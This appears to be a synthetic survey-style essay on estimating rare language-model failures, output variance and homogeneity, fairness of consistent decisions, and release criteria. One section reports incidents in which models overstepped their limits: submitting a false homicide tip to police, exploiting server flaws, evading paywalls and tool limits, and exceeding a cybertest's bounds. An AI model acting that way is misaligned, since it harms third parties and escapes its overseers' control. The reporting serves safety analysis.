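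The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the clean test alone can't show that. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that people query language models billions of times a day. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that failures that never appear during development are likely to become prominent in use.

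The 3/n bound also assumes that the test requests are independent and that the judge catches every failure, and real tests often don't meet these conditions. Running 100 prompts 30 times each gives 3,000 runs, but not 3,000 independent requests. If a model fails only on a kind of request that makes up one in a thousand, a random set of 100 prompts has about a 90% chance of not including it, and repeating those prompts won't help. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

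### Rare answers to a single request

A failure can be rare because few users send the request that triggers it, or because the model answers a common request badly only once in many attempts. Larsen's small models sometimes switched between refusing and complying within a few runs, but rarer switches take thousands of runs to find.

Angell and colleagues looked for such failures by sending 313 harmful requests to five small models 10,000 times each, at temperature 1. The requests contained no jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. A judge model marked each answer, and the table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful answer.

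| Model | One greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples it gave harmful answers to more.

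The last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would put 63% of all requests in that column through its errors alone. The judge must have erred less often than that on Olmo-3-7B's answers, because that model's figure is only 17.9%. But errors may have been more common on other models' answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that one answer per request misses many rare failures.

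Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then corrects for the change:

1. They record the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on safe and unsafe examples. Adding the average difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely.
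2. They sample answers from this unsafe version, and the judge marks which ones are harmful.
3. They give each harmful answer a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the answers is the estimate.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in 10. If we draw 500 samples from the original model, there is a 95% chance that none will be harmful. The same number from the unsafe version would include about 50 harmful answers. If each of those 50 is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate of the original model's harmful answer rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000.

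In the experiments, importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimate is correct on average if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if it very rarely produces one kind of harmful answer, a small sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. Testers also need access to the model's internal activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

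Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without using the unsafe version. They pause at intervals, use the model's internal activations to identify the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the failure, and shift the remaining effort towards those answers.

Testers need a way to check estimates of events too rare for plain sampling to confirm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method for scoring estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method lets testers penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety work because underestimating a risk gives false reassurance.

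Even if the probability of a harmful answer to one request is known exactly, it applies only to that wording. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change this probability by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore needs to know how it varies across all the requests users will send, including those not tested.

### Forecasting beyond the test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the most dangerous request in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the highest and lowest values in a sample. Their method has four steps:

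1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. For a deployment with n requests, extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

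The theory predicts a straight line near the top of the scale if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the largest probability then shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In the made-up example below, the factor is one half, so the exponent goes from −8 to −4, −2 and −1.

| Number of requests | Probability for the most dangerous one | Source |
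|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests would almost certainly not see the behaviour. But the forecast is that a deployment with 100 times as many requests would include one that produces it in one answer out of ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to make forecasts, which they compared with the results for up to 90,000 others. To test forecasts of the chance that at least one answer fails, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 requests.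 The table compares the method's average error, in orders of magnitude, with that of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability, from 1,000 test requests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance that at least one answer fails, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

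The bell curve did badly because it relies on typical requests, which contain little information about the most dangerous ones. It also underestimated the probability for the most dangerous request 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

The extreme-value forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50, which is a lot for a release decision. However, 72% were within one order of magnitude of the truth, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of these large misses probably concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute difference was below 0.02. A forecast of one in a trillion when the truth is one in a billion is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but it would seldom change a decision.

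Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, such as an instruction to mix two named substances, because this can be calculated without sampling. But a model can word the same instruction in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked them for a key ingredient. Their forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also correctly predicted, 75% of the time, whether the model would show the behaviour in more than half of its answers to at least one request.

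One study forecast misaligned actions by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept changes that would temporarily shut it down, under up to 90,000 different sets of background instructions. When none of the test instructions made the harmful option more likely than the other, the forecasts of its highest probability were off by 0.14 on average. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act.

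The tests extrapolated by about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion covers six, though Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of requests because this needs only "slightly more extrapolation" on their graph. Their forecasts overestimated more as the distance grew. Each forecast also depends on a line fitted to ten requests, so a different test set can give quite a different result.

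The most important assumption is that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. They suggest drawing test requests from past use or a small trial release, but attackers adapt to a new model, and customers find new uses for it. An airline that tested its agent in a quiet month would learn little about the requests it gets when a storm cancels hundreds of flights.

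*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models, two of them leading commercial ones, use extreme amounts of computing resources. These probabilities varied substantially with both the model and the distribution of prompts. A developer who publishes such a probability therefore needs to describe both the model and the population of requests.

Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to estimate the probability for each test request and extreme value theory to extend the results to new ones. They report accurate predictions of both average and worst-case harm. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent to make its failures easier to forecast. It splits the training tasks into a small set for forecasting and a large set that stands in for deployment, and trains the agent so that the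 worst case in the large set can be predicted from the small one. This could make a limit on tail risk easier to check, although a predictable worst case can still be unacceptable.

### Severe failures outside the test

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its models affected real websites. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company describes the impact as minimal.

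The best-known case happened on July 18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit forms in general.

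The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, more than two months later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

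To calculate a failure rate from one false tip, a reader would also need to know how many pages the model visited and how many had a form it should have left alone. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that accounts of AI incidents usually lack these counts. They use incidents to classify causes but refuse to derive rates from them, and they call for registries that record how many systems are in service and how many hours they have run or tool calls they have made.

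A failure rate is useful only if its denominator counts the right runs. In a September 2026 assessment of more serious incidents, Anthropic described four cases, with seven runs in total, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises should have had no internet connection but were misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of that exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The table shows how much the rate depends on which runs the denominator includes.

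| Runs or transcripts counted | Incident runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK test of Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests with suspected internet access (first search) | 6 of about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access (wider search) | 7 of 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

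The lowest rate is the least informative, because its denominator includes hundreds of millions of transcripts that showed no sign of internet access. The highest rate applies only to one model, with its usual safeguards switched off, on one kind of hacking task. It comes from 43 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. The incident counts may also be too low, because Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident.

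These failures seem to have been rare mainly because the circumstances that led to them were rare. When Anthropic recreated the main features of one incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Thirty runs in that situation before release would almost certainly have revealed the problem, even though millions of runs in other situations could have missed it. Anthropic's testing before release did not find it because no exercise had combined mixed signs about whether the network was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution.

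## Whether low unpredictability makes sense as a goal for a general assistant

Whether lower unpredictability improves an assistant depends on what people mean by "unpredictability" and what they ask the assistant to do. For example, a developer could make an assistant more predictable by having it suggest the same slogan to every customer who asks for one, but few customers would want that.

### Four kinds of predictability

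People who call a system predictable may have any of four properties in mind:

- Repeatability: the same input gives the same output.
- Stability under rewording: equivalent inputs give equivalent outputs.
- Foreseeability: an observer can tell in advance what the system will do.
- Self-assessment: the system can indicate when it is likely to fail.

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean only self-assessment, and they measure repeatability and stability under rewording separately. But their case for predictability also relies on foreseeability, since they prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails less often but surprisingly, and they cite nuclear regulators who model thousands of possible failures in advance. Foreseeability is a different property from self-assessment, because a list of likely failures is useful even if the reactor cannot report its own state.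 An agent's confidence ratings can also be useful when nobody knows beforehand which requests it will get wrong.

Three simple systems show that a system can have some of these properties without others. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, for example to check whether a file has changed. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives an unrelated string, and nobody can predict the string without running the function. Nobody can predict a single roll of a fair die, but 6,000 rolls will almost always include between 900 and 1,100 sixes. The third system is a language model that refuses every request.

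| System | Repeatable | Stable under rewording | Foreseeable | Indicates its own failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash function | Yes | No | Only by running it | No |
| Fair die | No | Does not apply | Only over many rolls | No |
| Model that always refuses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it always reports zero confidence |

A language model on a deterministic server with a fixed seed is like a hash function, because its answers are repeatable but nobody knows in advance how it will answer a new request. A die is not repeatable, but it still allows planning because the odds are known. Similarly, an airline that knows 1% of its refunds will be wrong, and roughly what each mistake costs, can set money aside, although this does not help the passengers who get the wrong refunds.

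A model that always refuses is predictable in all four ways but useless. Under the scoring rules of Rabanser and colleagues, it would score perfectly on outcome consistency, and on predictability too if it always rated its confidence at zero. A limit on unpredictability therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of usefulness.

### The argument that the goal is incoherent

The case against low unpredictability as a goal for a general assistant has three premises:

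1. Saying that a model's answers vary little requires a standard for which answers count as the same.
2. The right standard depends on the task.
3. A general assistant has no single task.

If all three are true, no single variance score is right for a general assistant.

Measuring unpredictability requires a standard for which differences between replies matter. Comparing texts character by character requires no knowledge of the task, but it counts two correct replies in different words as a change. Comparing embeddings allows more variation in wording, but it matches human judgement unevenly. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, showed 11 people 105 pairs of responses from GPT-4o and asked whether a user would find the two meaningfully different. The correlation between the majority verdict and the distance between embeddings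 was 0.78 overall, but only 0.43 for questions with one correct answer. Language models given the differences that mattered for each type of task reached correlations between 0.90 and 0.94.

The same study lists eight types of task to support the claim that the standard depends on the task. Good answers can vary in a different way for each type.

| Type of task | Example | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
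| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing of substance |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer the model gives |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The number |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open design problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
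| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Theme, tone, plot and so on |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view |

Rolling an imaginary die is the clearest case in which low variance is a fault. A model that always answers "4" is perfectly consistent and perfectly accurate, because 4 is always a valid roll. The fault is visible only across many runs, where the answers should vary as much as the rolls of a real die.

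Encouraging varied answers without considering the task can make them worse. Jain and colleagues collected five responses to each of 344 prompts from five models. With higher temperatures or a general instruction to give different answers, the models gave about two different answers on average to questions with only one correct answer, so at least one was usually wrong. The researchers' method has the model classify the task first and then tells it what may vary. With this method, the three commercial models kept to one answer on questions with only one correct answer, and on mathematics problems the method produced two or three ways to reach the solution.

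The third premise is true of the assistant as a whole, but a single request usually has one task, and a tester can choose a standard to suit it. Accuracy benchmarks already do this. They check a program by running it and a sum by comparing it with an answer key, then average the results. If different standards made an average variance score incoherent, mean accuracy would be incoherent too.

People also seem to find the right standard without much help. Jain and colleagues gave a second group of 11 people a definition of "different" for each type of task, and this group's majority verdicts correlated at 0.90 with those of the group given only the general question. Agreement between individuals ranged from 99% on questions with one correct answer to 74% on creative writing.

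Higher accuracy is better on every task, but more variation is better on some tasks and worse on others. Suppose half of an assistant's requests are for refund decisions and half are for slogans, and the score is the share of answers that match when a request is repeated. A model that repeats its decisions and varies its slogans scores 50%. So does a model that does the reverse, although it is much worse at both jobs. A model that repeats everything scores 100%. Scoring the two kinds of request separately would avoid this problem.

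Rabanser and colleagues reach a similar view. They consider consistency essential for an agent that writes code in an automated pipeline, but expect a brainstorming tool to produce different ideas each time. An agent that always takes the same steps is easier to audit, but may adapt less well to obstacles. They therefore suggest that users weight each part of the reliability score according to their purpose, or leave out the parts that conflict with it.

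This works well for the airline, which knows what it wants the model for, but less well for the developer of a general assistant, because no one set of weights suits all its customers. Anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can also abuse them by leaving out whatever the model does badly.

### Fixing decisions and letting ideas vary

Defenders of low unpredictability can reply that only part of an answer has to stay the same. For each request, the tester defines a function g that picks out the part that should not change, and measures the variation in g(answer) instead of in the whole answer. For a refund request, g could return the decision and the amount. For a slogan, it could return whether the text makes a false claim about the product. Low variation in g(answer) is then a sensible goal for both requests, provided the fixed part is also correct, since a model can make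 the same harmful decision every time.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, draw a related distinction between three goals:

- Bitwise determinism means that the output is identical every time.
- Distributional reproducibility means that different answers keep appearing with the same frequencies, as with a die.
- Semantic stability means that the meaning, the safety and the rules stay the same while the wording changes.

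Critics of determinism argue that it hides a model's uncertainty, its rare harmful outputs and its alternative ways of reasoning. They think developers should prioritize distributional reproducibility and semantic stability.

This is a good objection to tests that take one greedy answer per question, but a weaker one to repeatability itself. Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism in a way that rules out sampling, yet a deterministic server can sample with a recorded seed. A tester who uses 1,000 seeds sees up to 1,000 different answers and can reproduce each one. Gond and colleagues take the more moderate position that only some tasks, such as audits, evaluations and software testing, need determinism, and that creative work benefits from randomness.

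The amount of a refund should clearly stay fixed from run to run, but it is less clear how much a factual answer may vary, because an answer also selects which facts to mention. A model that explains why Newton is famous might stress gravity on one run and mathematics on the next, and both answers would be true. If the question is who was responsible for a war, a change of emphasis can change which side the answer blames. Jain and colleagues accept different factual perspectives on encyclopedia questions, but warn that a model could misrepresent historical events if it pursues variety in the wrong way.

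It is also hard to say in general whether variation in advice is harmful. Different suggestions for a Mother's Day gift are harmless. But a passenger who asks whether to accept a voucher or insist on cash will probably act on the answer, so two passengers in the same position could end up with different amounts of money. A small change in wording can also turn a reply into a commitment, as when "You may be entitled to a refund" becomes "You are entitled to a refund."

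### Prompts that only look equivalent

Consistent answers to reworded requests are desirable only if the requests are equivalent. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" and "Name one Spanish-speaking country" share a subject and several words, but the first has one right answer and the second has about twenty. An airline passenger who writes "I cancelled my flight" may have very different rights from one who writes "My flight was cancelled".

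Paraphrase tests reward a model for giving the same answer when only the wording changes, so a model that also gives the same answer when the meaning changes can do well on them. If its answer doesn't depend on who cancelled the flight, it can be consistent across every paraphrase of each request and still give one of the two passengers the wrong answer. A balanced test would therefore include pairs of similar requests that need different answers, all of which a model that always refuses would fail, even though it would pass every paraphrase test.

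Small differences in wording can also add up to a different request. A passenger might ask for a "refund", "my money back", "compensation" or "damages". Many people would accept each neighbouring pair as nearly the same request, but an airline can owe a refund without owing damages. If nearly equivalent requests always had to get the same answer, all four of these would get the same one. There has to be a boundary somewhere, and close to it a small change in the request should change the answer, so an abrupt change is not in itself a fault.

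Researchers can misjudge what counts as a small change. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. They list a "formatting tweak" among the minor variations, although it adds strict rules such as a ban on titles and colons. Other versions were meant to improve the ideas, for example by giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic suggestions.

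Part of the variance in originality that the study attributes to the prompt therefore comes from models following instructions, and a customer would want that part to be large. Differences between repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas.

### What uniform answers cost

The best-known evidence that language models offer too little variety comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from every model, at temperature 1. For each model and request, they averaged the embedding similarity of all pairs of responses. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Identical texts score 1, and randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

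Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a social media page. Switching assistants may therefore add less variety than users expect. Users can easily miss this uniformity because each sees only one slogan and may be happy with it until a competitor publishes a similar one.

The study also suggests a possible cause. Developers often train language models with reward models, which are programs that score answers in place of people. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each response and found that reward models' scores matched these ratings less well when people considered several responses about equally good. Training with a reward model that favours one of several equally good answers could lead a language model to give mainly that one.

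In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that responses to different requests are a poor comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a style, so they score as similar even if their ideas differ. Among the original study's responses, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Pairs of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of this criticism and describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

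The two teams also disagree about the study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of responses, which compare time to a river and to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. Among responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. Among those from 15 newer models, the shares were 80% and 14%. With this correction, the responses look more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is not typical.

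People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might often choose that metaphor too. Neither study can show whether they would, because neither has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, do have human answers, for three other tasks. The answers include 87 short stories, 3,047 unusual uses for everyday objects and 659 slogans for a smartphone. The researchers compare models with people by the ratio

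ρ = (1 − average similarity of model answers) / (1 − average similarity of human answers).

A value of 1 means that a model's answers are as varied as those of different people. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were below 1 on all three tasks. The table compares some of these results with ratios based on the stories' plots, or on whether two answers propose the same use.

| Task and model | ρ from the full text | ρ from the plot or use |
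|---|---|---|
| Stories, GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Unusual uses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The measures have different scales, so the columns are only roughly comparable. They suggest that some of the uniformity is in the wording, but that models also repeat plots and ideas more than people do.

Azad and Baten also model how the cost grows as more people use the same model. If v is the value of having a distinctive answer, Δ is the excess similarity of model answers over human ones, and X other people use the model, the loss is

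v × (1 − e^(−XΔ)).

For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ is 0.331, so by the formula a user loses 28% of the value if one other person uses the model and 96% if ten do. These percentages illustrate the idea but do not measure a real loss. The formula treats excess similarity as the rate at which answers clash, but an embedding score of 0.331 does not mean that a third of slogans are too close to another one. It also leaves out the editing people do before publishing.

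The ratio ρ depends heavily on how people use the model. When Azad and Baten had GPT-5.4 write slogans under 32 different personality descriptions, ρ rose from 0.18 to 0.93. That increase would reduce the modelled loss with ten other users from 96% to about 26%. Raising the temperature from the lowest to the highest setting they tried also increased ρ for every model and task. Much of the uniformity therefore comes from many people asking in the same way with the same settings.

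Prompts seem better at spreading answers over existing ideas than at adding new ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. But the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas as a whole remained similar to one another and leaned towards digital technology.

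Researchers have not agreed on the cause. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier studies most consistently attribute it to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. But *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites work in which models trained on human preferences could outperform untuned ones in comparisons that accounted for quality. Preliminary experiments by Jain and colleagues also suggest that this training need not reduce the differences that matter to users, even if it makes token choice less varied.

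### Consistency and fairness

Consistency has a moral side when a model makes decisions about people. On one view, a decision-maker should treat like cases alike, and formal rules exist partly to protect people from the whims of individual officials. Rabanser and colleagues add the practical reason that a company risks legal liability and damage to its reputation if it treats customers in the same circumstances differently.

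A philosopher and a law professor who have written about automated hiring and lending argue that the principle is weaker than it looks. They point out that two people are alike only with respect to some purpose, so fairness needs a standard of sameness just as variance does. A screening program that accepts one good typist and rejects an equally good one does its job badly, which is a loss for the employer. In their view, this does not in itself wrong the rejected applicant, because an employer has no general duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Discrimination by race or sex is still wrong, and a decision that breaks a promise or departs from published criteria may be wrong too.

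They see a more serious problem when many employers use the same program, or programs trained on the same data. Suppose ten employers use a program that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If it is perfectly consistent, the same 10% get ten rejections. If the employers instead use ten programs that make errors independently, the chance that a qualified applicant gets ten rejections is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but in the first, one group loses access to all ten jobs. The two scholars argue that such exclusion needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even serving the employers' interests may not be enough.

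As a remedy, they propose keeping several models of about equal accuracy and choosing one at random for each decision. If one model overlooks Alice and another overlooks Juan, both will get an interview somewhere. Ordinary variance between runs is a poor substitute because it can produce a bad decision as easily as a good one, whereas their method chooses only among models that pass an accuracy threshold.

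The argument is strongest for opportunities such as jobs and loans, where several choices may be about equally reasonable and a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. It gives little support to random refund decisions. The airline has published its rules and passengers rely on them, which is one of the exceptions the two scholars allow. Most claims also have a right answer, and a passenger wrongly refused a refund cannot get it from another airline.

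Randomness has costs in hiring as well. It favors people who can apply repeatedly, and it makes a rejection harder to contest. Recording the seed would help with appeals, because an auditor could then reproduce a decision that nobody could have predicted. But the employers would have to draw their seeds independently, because if they all derived the seed from the applicant's name, the same people would again get ten rejections.

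## Whether release decisions should weigh variance or rare failures

The simplest release rule is to choose the model whose mistakes cost the least on average. If every failure costs the same and the total cost is the sum of the individual costs, variance doesn't affect the choice. Suppose an airline receives 100,000 refund requests and loses $50 on each wrong answer. If models A and B both fail 20% of the time, the expected loss with either is 20,000 × $50, or $1 million.

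The uncertainty of the total is also the same. If the requests are independent, each has a one-in-five chance of being a kind that Model A can't handle, and a one-in-five chance of a random failure by Model B. The number of failures has a standard deviation of about 126 for either model, so the total loss will usually be within about 1% of $1 million.

This argument supports average loss as a release criterion. Average loss differs from mean accuracy, which counts a trivial mistake and a disaster as one failure each. Rare, severe failures count for more in the average loss, provided that someone can estimate how often they occur and how much harm they cause.

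### When variation changes the cost

Failures do more harm when they come all at once and overload the people who correct them than when they are spread out. Suppose that the airline gets 1,000 requests a day and its staff can correct 300 wrong refunds. Model B makes about 200 errors every day and will practically never exceed 300. Model A is more consistent, but its errors come from a common cause, partly used tickets, which might make up 600 of the day's requests after a storm. Staff would correct half of those errors and leave 300 passengers waiting. Model A is therefore the worse choice here, even if it makes fewer errors than Model B on quiet days.

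Model A is better when a job repeats the same kind of step. If a travel agency submits ten identical claims and needs all ten to be right, Model A succeeds 80% of the time and Model B 11% (0.8¹⁰). If the ten steps are unrelated, both models have an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

Irreversible actions make variation harder to tolerate. The airline can correct a refund that was too small, but it can't restore the only copy of a deleted file. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and such correction is often impossible once an agent has acted in the real world. A single loss can also bankrupt a small company before later gains can offset it.

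The cost of checking often matters most. Suppose an employee can check an answer for $2 or handle a request from scratch for $8, and partly used tickets make up 20% of requests. The table shows the cost of 1,000 requests, excluding the cost of running the model.

| Procedure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Staff handle all partly used tickets | $1,600 | $9,600 |
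| Staff check every answer and redo the wrong ones | $3,600 | $3,600 |

Model A is much cheaper if the airline knows which requests to send to staff. Without that knowledge, both models cost the same.

A more accurate model can expose customers to more errors, because checking every answer is worthwhile only while errors are common. With these prices, checking costs $2 per answer plus $8 per error and saves $50 per error, so it is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 2/42, or 4.8%. At 95% accuracy, the airline should check everything, and no wrong refund gets through. At 96%, it saves $320 per 1,000 requests by checking nothing, and 40 passengers get a wrong answer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds the same kind of jump in a more general setting, where a small change in ability can switch a worker from checking the AI's output to accepting it unchecked.

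A company can also check a sample in advance and use it to decide which answers to release without review. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a system in which one program proposes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first program tries again, up to a set number of rounds, and then a person takes over. Their method chooses the minimum score and the number of rounds as follows:

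1. Experts mark a sample of the answers that would have passed.
2. For each combination of score and rounds, the method calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the company's limit.
3. It approves the combinations for which this probability is very low, after allowing for the number of combinations tested.
4. Among these, it picks the one that would let the AI handle the most requests.

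If the error rate must be below 5% and only one combination is tested, 59 answers without an error would be enough for 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing more combinations, or finding any errors, raises the number of answers needed.

On questions about financial reports, the share of work the system could take over rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts marked more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high scores, either exceeded the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of the work. The guarantee covers the number of errors but not their severity, and it assumes that neither program changes after the test.

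### Why inconsistent errors can be easier to repair

Running a model several times and taking the most common answer removes many inconsistent errors but no consistent ones. If Model B answers a refund request five times, at least three answers are right with a probability of

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94.

With 11 runs, the probability that the majority vote is correct is 98.8%. Model A's accuracy stays at 80% regardless of the number of runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that a vote's accuracy approaches 100% as runs are added, if the runs are independent and each is right more than half the time. The correct answer can also win the vote when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are all different.

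A reliable checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, helps Model B even more. Model B then needs an average of 1.25 attempts per task, and only 0.03% of tasks remain unsolved after five attempts, compared with 20% for Model A. The result in the table is therefore reversed when checking is automatic and takes little effort.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) overstates how much voting reduces error. It gives the error of a vote over m independent runs as eᵐ, where e is the error rate of one run. For Model B and five runs this would be 0.03%, but that is the chance that all five runs fail. A vote fails when three of them agree on a wrong answer, so its error can be as high as 5.8%. The paper is right that voting does not help if the errors are perfectly correlated.

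Real models fall between A and B, so they gain less than B would. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024 that solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A second small model, Gemma-7B, tended to struggle with the same problems, so adding it would help less than its average accuracy suggests.

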